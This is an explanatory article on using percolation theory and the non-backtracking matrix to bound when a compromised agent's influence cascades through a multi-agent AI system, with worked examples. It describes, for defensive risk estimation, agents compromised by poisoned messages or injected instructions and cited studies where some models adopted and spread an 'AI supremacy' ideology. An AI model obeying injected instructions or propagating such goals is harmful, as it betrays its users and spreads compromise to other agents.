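# Estimating when a compromised agent's influence spreads through a multi-agent system with the non-backtracking eigenvalue

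## What does it mean for one compromised agent to cause a cascade?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, chooses a next step and acts through tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a messaging function. Developers increasingly run these agents in groups that divide a task and read one another's output. If one agent takes in a false claim or a malicious command, its next message can pass that content to other agents, whose messages can spread it further. Sometimes the content stops after one or two agents. A cascade occurs when it reaches a large share of the group.

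Whether a cascade is possible depends on the transmission probability, p, which is the chance that a compromised agent compromises a given neighbour over one link. Percolation theory, the branch of probability that studies how randomly chosen links join up into connected groups, shows that spread stays local until p passes a critical value, above which a cascade becomes possible. *Percolation on sparse networks* (Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová, 2014) derives a lower bound on that critical value for large sparse networks from the network's links alone. It uses the non-backtracking matrix, a table of which link can follow which without going straight back to the previous agent. The bound depends on a particular model of how content travels.

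### The communication graph

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. In a communication graph, the nodes are agents, and a link exists wherever one agent's output can enter another's input. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how errors spread among collaborating agents, defines these links in a way that an operator can measure. It uses logs of which messages went where to build the graph, with a link from agent j to agent i when j's output enters i's context, the text from which i generates its next output. An agent's degree is the number of links it has.

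Messages are only one kind of link through which a fault can spread. In *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, Russo (2026) also lists shared code, shared resources such as caches, delegated tasks and approval decisions, and warns that a connection missing from the records is unknown rather than absent. In July 2026, for example, a large group of supposedly isolated agents used a shared package cache to exchange messages. Adding a link never reduces how far a fault can spread, so missing links can only make a graph underestimate the spread.

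Some links run one way, for example when a planning agent writes to workers that never write back. The simplest theory still treats every link as two-way, with the same p in both directions.

### What counts as compromise

Harmful content enters the group through a seed, an agent compromised from outside the group. It may arrive as a poisoned message, which delivers false or harmful content through a channel the agent normally relies on. It may also arrive as an injected instruction, which is a command hidden in material the agent is supposed to treat as data, such as a web page. The agent carries out the command as if its user had given it. The theory applies in the same way to both cases because it depends only on whether each agent is currently compromised.

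Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim only when its output commits to the claim or uses it as a working premise. Receiving the claim is not enough. Suppose the claim is that a project needs a certain version of a software library. An agent has adopted it if it states that the project needs that version, or if its conclusions would not hold without that premise. An agent that repeats the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it.

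For a cascade, the agent must also be able to pass the content on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of goals and ideologies that spread between agents, includes this requirement in one of its experiments. Two agents exchange messages and then lose the conversation, keeping only their files. A language-model judge counts the target as infected if its files reflect the content and also contain directives likely to make the agent spread it on waking. In the other experiment, with a coding team of six agents, the judge instead scores each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, which means clear advocacy of the ideology, counts as infection.

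The value of p depends on the choice of test. A strict test will yield a lower p than a lenient one from the same transcripts. When Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideological messages over up to ten hops, some kept spreading about as well as before while the original ideology dissolved. In those chains, p held steady if compromise means passing on some version of the message, but fell if it means passing on the original ideology. Anyone who estimates p has to choose one meaning and use it throughout.

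Russo treats code changes written by agents as nodes and splits transmission into three steps: the receiver is exposed to the fault, the receiver incorporates it, and review fails to detect it. The transmission probability p is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the steps before it. With invented figures of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75, p is 0.3. A control that halves any one of these probabilities halves p without changing the graph. *Mind Viruses* reports that harmful content spread less well than benign content, and that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave near-total immunity. So p can vary widely on the same graph, and the same group of agents may be safe against one piece of content but exposed to another.

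### The independent cascade model

The standard model of step-by-step spread is the independent cascade. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) analysed it for product marketing. Applied to agents, it works as follows.

1. At step 0 the seed is compromised and no other agent is.
2. An agent that became compromised at one step gets a single chance, at the next step, to compromise each neighbour that is still clean. Each chance succeeds with probability p, independently of everything that happened before.
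3. Whether or not a chance succeeds, the agent gets no second one over that link. Compromised agents stay compromised.
4. The process stops at the first step that compromises nobody new.

With n agents this takes at most n steps, since every step before the last adds at least one agent. The process looks hard to analyse because each step depends on which agents were compromised at the step before. Kempe and colleagues simplify it by treating each attempt as the flip of a biased coin. The outcome is the same whether we flip a coin at the moment of the attempt or before the process begins, so we can flip all the coins in advance, keep the links whose coin came up "success" and delete the rest. An agent ends up compromised if and only if a path of kept links joins it to the seed.

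This is bond percolation, the study of how large the connected groups in a graph are when each link is kept independently with probability p. One coin flip per link is enough, even though influence can travel in either direction, because the process never uses both directions of the same link. If agent u is compromised before its neighbour v, then u gets its chance to compromise v, and v never tries u because u is already compromised. If both are compromised at the same step, neither tries the other. The seed's final reach is therefore exactly the connected group that contains it. *Tight Bounds for Influence in Diffusion Networks and Application to Bond Percolation* (2014) states the equivalence under the same condition, symmetric probabilities on an undirected graph.

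Take four agents in a square, with links A–B, B–D, D–C and C–A, and let A be the seed. Suppose the coins keep every link except C–A. In the cascade, A compromises B but fails on C, then B compromises D, then D compromises C. In the percolated graph, all four agents are connected, with B one link from A, D two links away and C three. Each agent's distance from A equals the step at which it is compromised, and this match holds in general. *Bond Percolation in Small-World Graphs with Power-Law Distribution* (Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues, 2022) states that the nodes newly infected at time t have the same distribution as the nodes at distance t from the seed in the percolated graph. The example also shows that an agent can still be compromised after an attempt on it fails, if a longer route to it stays open.

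### Giant components and the branching ratio

When p is small, percolation on a large graph leaves kept links that form only small groups, whose average size stays the same as the graph grows. Above a value of p called the percolation threshold, one group, the giant component, holds a fixed fraction of all nodes however large the graph becomes. A seed starts a cascade if it is inside the giant component, and otherwise compromises a handful of agents at most.

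The branching ratio, R, explains why there is a threshold. It is the average number of new agents that each newly compromised agent compromises while nearly all the others are still clean. One seed leads on average to R agents at the first step, R² at the second and R³ at the third. If R is below 1, these numbers shrink, and the expected total, counting the seed, is 1/(1−R). Russo's examples show how steeply this total climbs as R approaches 1: an R of 0.5 gives two compromised agents, 0.9 gives ten, and 0.99 gives a hundred. Once R reaches 1, the total has no finite value, though in a real group the growth ends because clean agents run out. *Mind Viruses* gives the same criterion as a rule of thumb, that content tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others.

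Measured ratios among language-model agents fall on both sides of 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.86 for errors among undefended agents in a ring, where each agent talks to two neighbours, and 1.21 on a scale-free graph, where a few agents have very many links. In the simulated populations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected early each passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The ratio later fell below 1 as uninfected agents grew scarce.

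A ratio above 1 does not make a cascade certain, because the seed may simply fail on all its links. Let S be the chance that spread from a seed keeps going in an unlimited population. Spread dies out only if it dies out from every agent that the seed compromises. When the number of those agents follows a Poisson distribution with mean R (the usual distribution for a count of many independent, individually unlikely events), the chance that all of them fizzle is exp(−RS). Hence

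S = 1 − exp(−RS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. Plotted against S, the right-hand side starts at zero with slope R and then bends downwards, so it can meet the line y = S again only if it starts out steeper than that line, which has slope 1. A nonzero solution therefore requires R to be greater than 1.

### A random graph with mean degree 5

Suppose we link pairs of agents at random in a system of 10,000, so that the average agent has five links. This is an Erdős–Rényi random graph, the standard test case in the field. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies it to a fleet of agents that depend on one another. If we keep each link with probability p, we get another random graph, with mean degree 5p and R = 5p.

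A link is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent than to a poorly connected one. Agents in this graph have five links on average, but an agent at the end of a link averages six. One of those six leads back to where the content came from, leaving five, so the estimate is 5p rather than 4p.

The threshold is therefore p = 0.2. The table shows the outcomes below and above it in the limit of a very large graph.

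| p | R | Chance that a random seed starts a cascade | Share of agents a cascade reaches | Average number compromised when no cascade starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 2 |
| 0.18 | 0.9 | 0 | – | 10 |
| 0.22 | 1.1 | 18% | 18% | 11 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 58% | 58% | 3 |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 80% | 80% | 2 |

At p = 0.1, the spread dies out after compromising an average of two agents, including the seed. At p = 0.3, the equation becomes S = 1 − exp(−1.5 S). Starting with S = 1 on the right and substituting each result back in gives 0.78, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.62, and the values eventually settle at about 0.58.

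The giant component's share of the agents, S, is both the chance that a randomly chosen seed sets off a large cascade and the fraction of agents that cascade reaches. In this example S is 58%, so a random seed has a 58% chance of lying inside the component, and if it does, the cascade reaches the whole component. The average reach over all seeds is S², or about 34%. Nagaraj and Lee advise designers to look at S instead of this average. Hardly any single run in the example ends near 34%, because either roughly 5,800 agents are compromised or about three are.

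Extra seeds make a large cascade more likely but not larger. With two random seeds at p = 0.3, the chance that at least one lies in the giant component rises to 83%, but the cascade still reaches about 58% of the group. At p = 0.1, a second seed adds about two more compromised agents.

The chance that a compromised agent starts a cascade matches the share of agents the cascade reaches, but this depends on links being two-way. Newman explains in *Random graphs as models of networks* that, with one-way links, the agents that can reach a large part of the graph and the agents that a large part of the graph can reach are different sets, possibly of different sizes. A monitoring agent that reads everything and writes to nobody can easily be compromised in a cascade but can never start one.

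For this graph, the theory is also accurate at finite size. Karrer and colleagues simulated percolation on a random graph of 10,000 nodes with mean degree 5, and the group sizes closely matched their calculations.

### What the model assumes

The results above depend on five assumptions. These may not hold for groups of language-model agents, because the agents are not connected at random and their attempts to compromise one another are not independent random events.

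- Attempts on different links succeed or fail independently. Xie and colleagues adopt this assumption for language-model agents within each round of interaction. It is open to an obvious doubt, since agents that run on the same underlying model may well fall for the same content. Epidemiology supplies another: *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows that if some carriers stay infectious for longer than others, no single value of p makes bond percolation match the epidemic exactly.
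- Every link has the same p. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002), showed that the average is enough if p varies at random from link to link. It is not enough if p goes with position. In *Mind Viruses*, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 took up an ideology of AI supremacy to which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune, and in a mixed group it would matter a good deal which of them held the best-connected posts.
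- Each link gets one try. Real agents exchange many messages. If the tries are independent, one can fold them into p: a 5% chance per message becomes 30% over seven messages, which in the example above is the difference between R = 0.25 and R = 1.5. Xie and colleagues instead give every compromised neighbour a fresh chance each round and let agents recover.
- The graph has few short loops, so that the surroundings of almost every node look like a tree. In a team where everyone talks to everyone, much of the spread arrives at agents who have already fallen, and R = 5p counts those arrivals as new.
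- The graph is very large. The coding team in *Mind Viruses* had six members, and a group "that holds a fixed fraction of all nodes however large the graph grows" has no strict meaning for six agents. Nagaraj and Lee treat their own large-fleet formulas as design heuristics, not as exact guarantees for a finite fleet.

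## Why does the non-backtracking eigenvalue mark the threshold?

In the random graph of the previous section, an agent at the end of a link has five further links on average, so the threshold is 1/5. That average is enough to find the threshold because the links are random. In a working system, a developer decides which agent reads which, and two systems whose agents have the same numbers of links can have different thresholds. Karrer and colleagues therefore start from the actual links. They write one equation for each direction of each link and find the value of p at which the equations first allow a giant component.

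### One equation for each direction of a link

An agent belongs to the giant component if at least one of its neighbours would still belong to it with the agent removed from the graph. Newman (2022), in *Message passing methods on complex networks*, shows why the agent must be removed first. Suppose a planning agent has two neighbours: a coder, which connects it to the giant component, and a tester with no other links. The tester also belongs to the giant component, but only through the planner, so it cannot be what connects the planner. We therefore can't find the chance that an agent lies outside the giant component by multiplying together the chances that each neighbour does in the full graph.

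Let H(i→j) be the probability that the link from agent i to agent j does not connect i to the giant component. Percolation may delete the link, which happens with probability 1 − p. Or the link survives, with probability p, but none of j's other links leads to the giant component. If what lies beyond each of those other links is independent of what lies beyond the rest, their probabilities multiply:

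H(i→j) = 1 − p + p × (product of H(j→k) over every neighbour k of j except i).

A graph with m links gives 2m such equations. To solve them, we guess a value for every H, compute the right-hand sides, and repeat with the results as new guesses until the values settle. Researchers call this message passing because each value acts as a message from j to i about what lies behind j. The chance that agent i belongs to the giant component is then 1 minus the product of H(i→j) over all its neighbours j. Averaging this chance over all agents gives S, the share of agents that a cascade reaches.

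The multiplication step requires a locally tree-like graph. If two of j's neighbours also talk to each other, the parts of the graph beyond their links to j overlap, and the product is no longer exact.

### Where the trivial solution loses stability

Setting every H to 1 solves the equations at any p, since the right-hand side becomes 1 − p + p = 1. This trivial solution describes a group without a giant component, and its stability depends on p. If we start the iteration with values slightly below 1, they return to 1 when there is no giant component and move towards another solution when there is one.

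A large graph in which every agent has three randomly chosen neighbours shows both outcomes. All links are alike, so the 2m equations reduce to one:

H = 1 − p + pH².

The equation H = 1 − p + pH² has solutions H = 1 and H = (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.4 the second solution is 1.5, which is not a probability. If we iterate the equation from H = 0.99, the shortfall from 1 shrinks from 0.0100 to 0.0080, 0.0063 and 0.0051, and eventually vanishes. At p = 0.6 the shortfall grows from 0.0100 to 0.0119, 0.0142 and 0.0170, and H settles at 2/3. An agent misses the giant component only if all three of its links fail to reach it, so S = 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

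While the shortfall is small, each round multiplies it by about 2p, because each link leads to two more. The shortfall therefore shrinks if p is below 1/2 and grows if p is above 1/2.

For a general graph, write H(i→j) = 1 − ε(i→j), where every ε is small. A product of terms such as (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) is then close to 1 − ε₁ − ε₂, and the equation becomes

ε(i→j) = p × (sum of ε(j→k) over every neighbour k of j except i).

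Karrer and colleagues collect the 2m values into a vector ε and write this as

ε = pBε.

Here B is the non-backtracking matrix, whose ones and zeros pick out the terms that belong in each sum. Each round of the iteration multiplies the current shortfalls by pB. After many rounds, the factor by which they grow or shrink per round settles at p times λ_B, the leading eigenvalue of B. (An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number λ for which some vector keeps its direction under the matrix and only changes its length by the factor λ. Since B has no negative entries, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that its leading eigenvalue is a real number and that the matching vector has no negative entries, so its entries can stand for small probabilities.)

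If pλ_B is below 1, the shortfalls vanish and no giant component exists. If pλ_B is above 1, they grow. The threshold of a large, sparse, locally tree-like graph is therefore

p = 1/λ_B.

This is the condition R = 1 again, with pλ_B as the branching ratio. Russo obtains the same condition by counting forwards from the seed. The expected number of transmissions over a link in one generation is p times the expected number that reached the link's starting agent in the previous generation, excluding any that came over the same link in the opposite direction. This calculation uses B with its rows and columns exchanged, which has the same eigenvalues as B.

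At about the same time as Karrer and colleagues, Hamilton and Pryadko (2014) derived the same eigenvalue condition for site percolation in *Tight lower bound for percolation threshold on a quasi-regular graph*. Site percolation keeps or deletes whole nodes instead of links, as if each agent were either susceptible or immune to the content. Hamilton and Pryadko note that the result extends easily to links.

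### The matrix for four agents

B has one row and one column for each direction of each link. The entry in row i→j and column k→l is 1 if k = j and l ≠ i, and 0 otherwise. A 1 means the second link starts where the first ends and does not lead straight back.

If we number the four agents in the previous section's square 1 to 4 and add one diagonal, the links are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4. B then has ten rows.

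| | 1→2 | 1→3 | 2→1 | 2→3 | 2→4 | 3→1 | 3→2 | 3→4 | 4→2 | 4→3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1→2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1→3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2→1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2→3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2→4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **3→1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
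| **3→2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3→4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4→2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4→3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for 2→3 has ones under 3→1 and 3→4, because content that went from agent 2 to agent 3 can go on to agent 1 or agent 4. It has a zero under 3→2.

*Percolation and localisation* (Martin, Rogers and Zanetti, 2025) describes λ_B as the growth rate of the number of non-backtracking walks, which are routes along links that never immediately reverse. This graph has 10 such walks of one link, 16 of two links, and 24, 36, 56, 84 and 128 of three to seven links. The ratio of each count to the previous one approaches λ_B ≈ 1.52. The reciprocal of λ_B, 0.66, estimates the threshold, although four agents are too few for a threshold in the strict sense.

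The degrees alone would give a slightly different number from the leading eigenvalue of B. That number is the mean excess degree, the average number of further links at the end of a link, and here it is 1.6. The two numbers coincide for large random graphs with given degrees. For example, both are 5 when links are placed randomly and the mean degree is 5. *Spectral redemption* (2013), a paper on detecting communities in networks, gives this equality as a heuristic, and *On the spectral radius of the non-backtracking matrix of the configuration model* (2024) adds theoretical support for it.

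For a particular graph, λ_B is safer to use than the mean excess degree. Russo gives an example with four agents that all talk to one another and two isolated agents. The mean excess degree is 2, which gives an estimated threshold of 1/2. Linking the two isolated agents lowers the mean excess degree to 12/7 and raises the estimated threshold to 7/12, although an extra link can never reduce spread. λ_B stays at 2. A new link adds rows and columns to B without changing the existing entries, so it can never lower λ_B.

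### Why steps straight back do not count

An agent cannot newly compromise the agent that compromised it. A calculation that let content go from agent 2 to agent 3 and back would count agent 2 as a new victim each time the content returned.

Using the adjacency matrix A leads to this error. A has one row and one column per agent and a 1 wherever two agents have a link, so its leading eigenvalue λ_A is the growth rate of all walks, including those that go back and forth over one link. Lin, Chen and Zhang (2016), in *Assessing Percolation Threshold Based on High-Order Non-Backtracking Matrices*, object that for every link, the adjacency calculation allows agent i to depend on j for its connection to the giant component and j to depend on i for the same connection, although both cannot be true at once.

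A k-regular graph, where every agent has k links, shows the size of the error. Each row of B contains k − 1 ones, so multiplying B by a vector of ones gives k − 1 in every entry, and λ_B = k − 1. Each row of A contains k ones, so λ_A = k. With random connections, the true threshold is 1/(k − 1), as Karrer and colleagues confirm by other methods, so 1/λ_B is correct and 1/λ_A is too low. For k = 3, 1/λ_B is 0.50 and 1/λ_A is 0.33. For k = 100, they are 0.0101 and 0.0100, and the difference hardly matters. In a ring, where k = 2, 1/λ_A is 0.5, but 1/λ_B gives the correct threshold of 1, since removing any fixed share of a long ring's links breaks it into short segments.

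Agents with many readers make the error much larger. In an example adapted from Hamilton and Pryadko, each agent in a large core has three randomly chosen neighbours within the core and ten extra readers that talk to no one else. The extra readers can be compromised but cannot pass anything on, so the threshold stays at 0.5. λ_B also stays at 2, but λ_A rises from 3 to 5 because walks can now go from a core agent to a reader and back in ten more ways, and 1/λ_A drops to 0.2. The mean excess degree is even further from λ_B, at about 6.8, because its calculation treats a well-connected agent's links as if they led to randomly chosen places.

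This argument assumes that compromised agents stay compromised. If an agent can recover, another agent that it compromised can compromise it again, which weakens the case for excluding steps straight back. Xie and colleagues, whose model allows recovery, use the adjacency eigenvalue.

### Why λ_A is never below λ_B

Karrer and colleagues prove that the adjacency eigenvalue errs in the same direction on every graph, giving a threshold estimate 1/λ_A that is never above 1/λ_B. Let B′ be the matrix B with backtracking allowed, so that any link out of j may follow the link i→j, including the one back to i. Give each link i→j the value that the leading eigenvector of A has at agent j. Multiplying by B′ adds up the values of j's neighbours, just as multiplying by A does, so the leading eigenvalue of B′ is λ_A. B′ is also B with some zeros turned into ones, and raising entries of a matrix without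 negative entries never lowers its leading eigenvalue. Hence λ_A ≥ λ_B. In the four-agent example, λ_A is 2.56 and λ_B is 1.52.

The reciprocal 1/λ_A marks a different transition. *The critical probability for percolation on finite graphs* (Christoph, Morawski and Wigderson, 2026) proves that, for every finite graph, if p is above 1/λ_A by some fixed percentage, percolation very probably leaves a component whose size is at least a constant times λ_A. It also proves that if p is below 1/λ_A by a fixed percentage, the largest component very probably has at most on the order of √n nodes, where n is the number of nodes in the graph.

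How much this matters for a cascade depends on how dense the graph is. When each agent has three neighbours, λ_A is 3, and at p = 0.4 the theorem guarantees only a component of some constant size, however many agents there are. A giant component still requires p above 0.5. When all n agents talk to one another, λ_A is n − 1, so a component of that order is a fixed share of the group. With 50 such agents, 1/λ_A is 0.0204 and 1/λ_B is 0.0208, so the choice of matrix makes little difference. Christoph and colleagues' theorem extends an older one by Bollobás and co-authors that covered only dense graphs. Karrer and colleagues present the older theorem as the counterpart of their own result for sparse graphs.

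### Why 1/λ_B is a lower bound when there are loops

Most communication graphs contain loops, which make the message-passing equations inexact. Karrer and colleagues show that the equations can only overestimate the size of the giant component.

Suppose agent j has two further neighbours that also talk to each other. If one of them turns out to have no connection to the giant component, the other is less likely to have one, because they share some of their routes. The chance that both lead nowhere is therefore higher than the product of the two separate chances. (Adding up the agents beyond each link also counts some of them twice, which pushes the estimated size of a component in the same direction.) So, for the true probabilities, the equation turns into an inequality:

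H(i→j) ≥ 1 − p + p × (product of H(j→k) over every neighbour k of j except i).

If the iteration starts from the true values, the inequality ensures that the first round lowers each H or leaves it unchanged. Lower values on the right-hand side produce lower values on the left, so no later round can raise any H. The iteration therefore settles at values no higher than the true ones, and the calculated giant component is at least as large as the real one.

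If a real giant component exists, the equations must therefore predict one too, which requires p to be at least 1/λ_B. So the true threshold cannot be lower than 1/λ_B. In a large graph, a cascade is impossible when p is below 1/λ_B, but may or may not be possible when p is above it. Trees need separate treatment because their λ_B is 0.

Timár, da Costa and colleagues (2017), in *Nonbacktracking expansion of finite graphs*, give a more visual explanation. They follow every non-backtracking walk out of an agent and treat each visit to an agent as a visit to a new one, which unrolls the graph into an infinite tree. For example, four agents that all talk to one another unroll into a tree in which every agent has three neighbours. The message-passing equations are exact on the tree, and its average branching is λ_B. In the real graph, content that goes round a loop comes back to agents that are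 already compromised, whereas in the tree it always reaches new ones.

Hamilton and Pryadko use a similar idea in their proof. They cut a loop at one link and join infinitely many copies of the graph into a chain at the cut. This leaves λ_B unchanged and cannot raise the threshold. Repeating the operation removes every loop and leaves a tree, for which 1/λ_B is the exact threshold. Their theorem applies to infinite graphs whose nodes fall into finitely many types.

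*On the accuracy of message-passing approaches to percolation in complex networks* (Allard and Hébert-Dufresne, 2019) found that, across 111 network datasets, the equations' error in predicting the size of the giant component tended to be largest for networks with only a few more links than a tree, where one might expect the equations to be more accurate. The error fell roughly in proportion to the number of extra links. The paper's explanation is that the equations in effect describe infinitely many copies of the network, with the links shuffled between copies. A few extra links are enough to join the copies into one infinite network, which has a threshold even if the original has none.

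### A smaller matrix with the same eigenvalue

B grows quickly, since it has two rows for every link. A result known as the Ihara–Bass formula replaces it with a matrix that has two rows for every agent. The main step is short. Let y_j be the sum of ε(j→k) over all the neighbours of j. The eigenvalue equation for B then becomes

λε(i→j) = y_j − ε(j→i),

because the sum leaves out only the link back to i. The same equation holds with i and j exchanged. Substituting one into the other gives

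(λ² − 1) ε(i→j) = λy_j − y_i.

Adding this up over all neighbours j of agent i leaves an equation with one unknown per agent:

λ²y − λAy + (D − I)y = 0.

D is the diagonal matrix of the agents' degrees, and I is the identity matrix. As a check, on a k-regular graph, y is the same for every agent in the leading solution, and the equation reduces to λ² − kλ + (k − 1) = 0. Its roots are k − 1 and 1, and the larger one is λ_B.

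The equation contains λ², so it is not yet an ordinary eigenvalue problem. Doubling the number of unknowns turns it into one, with the matrix

```
M = [ A   I − D ]
    [ I     0   ]
```

M has 2n rows and columns. According to Martin and colleagues, the eigenvalues of B that M lacks are all 1 or −1, so λ_B is also an eigenvalue of M whenever it exceeds 1. For the four agents above, M has 8 rows and B has 10. The reduction is much larger in a dense team. If 50 agents all talk to one another, B has 2,450 rows and 117,600 nonzero entries, while M has 100 rows and 2,550 nonzero entries.

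The equation for y also shows that the adjacency eigenvalue λ_A is strictly larger than the non-backtracking eigenvalue λ_B on every connected graph with at least one link. Hamilton and Pryadko derive this by multiplying the equation by y and dropping the term with D − I, which is positive.

### How close the bound comes to measured thresholds

Karrer and colleagues compared both bounds with the actual threshold on six networks. They calculated the threshold exactly for the random graph. For the others, they simulated percolation many times and estimated the threshold as the value of p at which the second-largest component is biggest. The largest component keeps growing as p rises, but the second-largest shrinks once the giant component begins to absorb the other components.

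| Network | Adjacency bound, 1/λ_A | Non-backtracking bound, 1/λ_B | Actual threshold | 1/λ_B as a share of the actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, mean degree 5 | 0.161 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 100% |
| Random graph with four communities | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 97% |
| Gnutella file-sharing network | 0.0759 | 0.0871 | 0.0967 | 90% |
| Electronic circuit | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.465 | 73% |
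| Internet, links between autonomous systems | 0.0140 | 0.0155 | 0.0231 | 67% |
| Amazon, items bought together | 0.0426 | 0.0562 | 0.097 | 58% |

The non-backtracking bound is at or below the actual threshold in every row, and closer to it than the adjacency bound is. It is nearly exact on the two computer-generated graphs, which are locally tree-like. The small gap for the graph with communities may be measurement error, since Russo found that a similar simulation method overshot known thresholds by one to three percent on graphs of the same size (100,000 nodes).

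On the real networks, the bound is 10% to 42% too low. If agents had the Amazon network's link structure and p were 0.07, p would be above the bound, but a cascade would still be impossible. An operator who relied on the bound would be too cautious. That is usually better than not being cautious enough, but it could mean paying for controls the system does not need.

An estimate of a cascade's size can be good even when the threshold estimate is poor. Timár and colleagues compared calculated and simulated sizes of the giant component over all values of p. For the same Internet snapshot, the bound on the threshold is a third too low, but the area between the two curves was only 0.07% of the area under the simulated one. The curves disagree in a narrow range of very small p, where the giant component is still tiny. The method fails for two kinds of network. One kind has many interlocking loops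 of different sizes, as in California's road network, where the area between the curves was 48% of the area under the simulated one. The other kind consists of separate communities with few links between them. Timár and colleagues built one without short loops, and the difference was still 32%.

Russo's simulations test the bound in a setting closer to software agents, using graphs generated to match how often coding agents' pull requests touch the same files. At 100,000 nodes, the bound 1/λ_B was 4.8% above the threshold calculated from the degrees alone, and the simulated transition was 14.3% above that threshold, so the bound again fell between the two. Across all the graph types Russo simulated, the bound exceeded the simulated transition in 17 of 2,160 runs, all on graphs of 30,000 nodes or fewer. A bound that holds in the limit of large graphs can therefore fail on individual finite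 graphs.

Short loops explain part of the gap in the table. B excludes walks that step straight back but still counts walks around a triangle. Lin and colleagues give the example of a ring built from triangles, where the true threshold is 1, the non-backtracking bound is 0.55 and the adjacency bound is 0.33. Matrices that also exclude walks around a triangle give bounds closer to the true threshold.

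A small, dense group inside a large, sparse network can also lower the bound. Martin and colleagues cite a result that when a finite group is embedded in an infinite tree-like network, λ_B for the whole is the larger of the two separate eigenvalues. Suppose ten agents that all talk to one another belong to a very large random network with mean degree 5. The group has an eigenvalue of 8 and the network has one of 5, so 1/λ_B is about 0.125, while the threshold for a cascade through the whole network is 0.2. For p between these values, content can spread to most of the ten agents but not far beyond them.

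*The localization of non-backtracking centrality in networks and its physical consequences* (2020) tested the estimate on 109 real networks and found this pattern in some of them. Simulations on those networks showed two transitions, and 1/λ_B matched only the one at which a small subgraph joins up. For such cases, Martin and colleagues propose using the largest eigenvalue whose eigenvector spreads over most of the network. On their generated networks with a dense core, the estimate from that eigenvalue came much closer to the simulated threshold, but they offer no general rule for choosing the eigenvalue. The new estimate approximates where the large transition lies but, unlike 1/λ_B, is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

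## What does the bound say about one finite system?

A percolation threshold describes graphs that grow without limit. In a system with a fixed number of agents, the average number compromised rises smoothly through p = 1/λ_B. For example, four agents that all talk to one another have λ_B = 2, so the bound is 0.5. The average number of compromised agents, counting the seed, is 2.81 at p = 0.4, 3.25 at p = 0.5 and 3.59 at p = 0.6. A small system may not have a transition at all, though Martin and colleagues observe that large finite networks often still have a less distinct one.

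Comparing pλ_B with 1 can still be informative, but it supports several claims. Russo distinguishes three: an upper bound on the expected reach, growth in a count of walks, and a giant cascade in a family of growing graphs.

### What changes when pλ_B passes 1

The bound holds for any graph, with or without loops. Every compromised agent other than the seed is reached by a path of successful attempts that never goes straight back along the link it just used. All the attempts along a given path of n links succeed with probability pⁿ. The expected number of further compromised agents is therefore at most the sum of pⁿ over all non-backtracking walks that start at the seed. This sum is finite whenever pλ_B is below 1, though it may be large.

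When pλ_B is above 1, the walk count grows by roughly that factor at each step, provided the seed can reach the part of the graph that produces the eigenvalue. For the four agents at p = 0.6, the expected numbers of transmissions are 1.8, 2.16, 2.59 and keep growing, although only three agents are left to compromise. The ceiling is then infinite. This does not mean the real cascade is large, because the count doesn't account for the fact that an agent can be compromised only once.

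The claim that a giant cascade can occur applies to a sequence of ever larger graphs. Russo requires these graphs to be sparse and locally tree-like. The part of each graph that carries the leading eigenvalue must also hold a fixed fraction of the agents and be reachable from the seed. Under these conditions, once pλ_B exceeds 1, a single seed has a positive chance of compromising a fixed fraction of the graph. Only this claim concerns a percolation threshold, because the others do not describe the share of agents compromised as the graph grows.

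An example adapted from Russo shows why p above 1/λ_B does not guarantee a large cascade. One tenth of the agents form a core in which each agent has three neighbours, and the rest form isolated pairs. If the links within the core are random, λ_B is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. At p = 0.6, a cascade can reach about 70% of the core, or 7% of all agents. If the core instead consists of separate groups of four, each agent in it still has three neighbours and λ_B is still 2, but no cascade exceeds four agents. The loops inside each group return content to agents that already have it.

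In the large sparse graphs of the previous section, a giant cascade can occur only above 1/λ_B, because the message-passing equations never underestimate the giant component. Many common agent system designs are not graphs of this kind.

### Stars, chains and one-way pipelines

One example is a system with p = 0.5 in which 20 workers communicate only with one orchestrator. A non-backtracking walk can go from a worker to the orchestrator and on to another worker, where it ends. No such walk has more than two links, so the long-run growth rate λ_B is 0 and the bound 1/λ_B is infinite. A check based on the bound would therefore give no warning at any value of p.

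A compromised orchestrator nevertheless compromises half of its workers on average, which makes 11 of the 21 agents including itself. A compromised worker has a 50% chance of compromising the orchestrator, which then compromises 9.5 of the other 19 workers on average. The expected total is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 9.5) = 6.25.

Even this average describes a single run poorly, because half the time the worker remains the only compromised agent, and otherwise about 11 or 12 agents are compromised.

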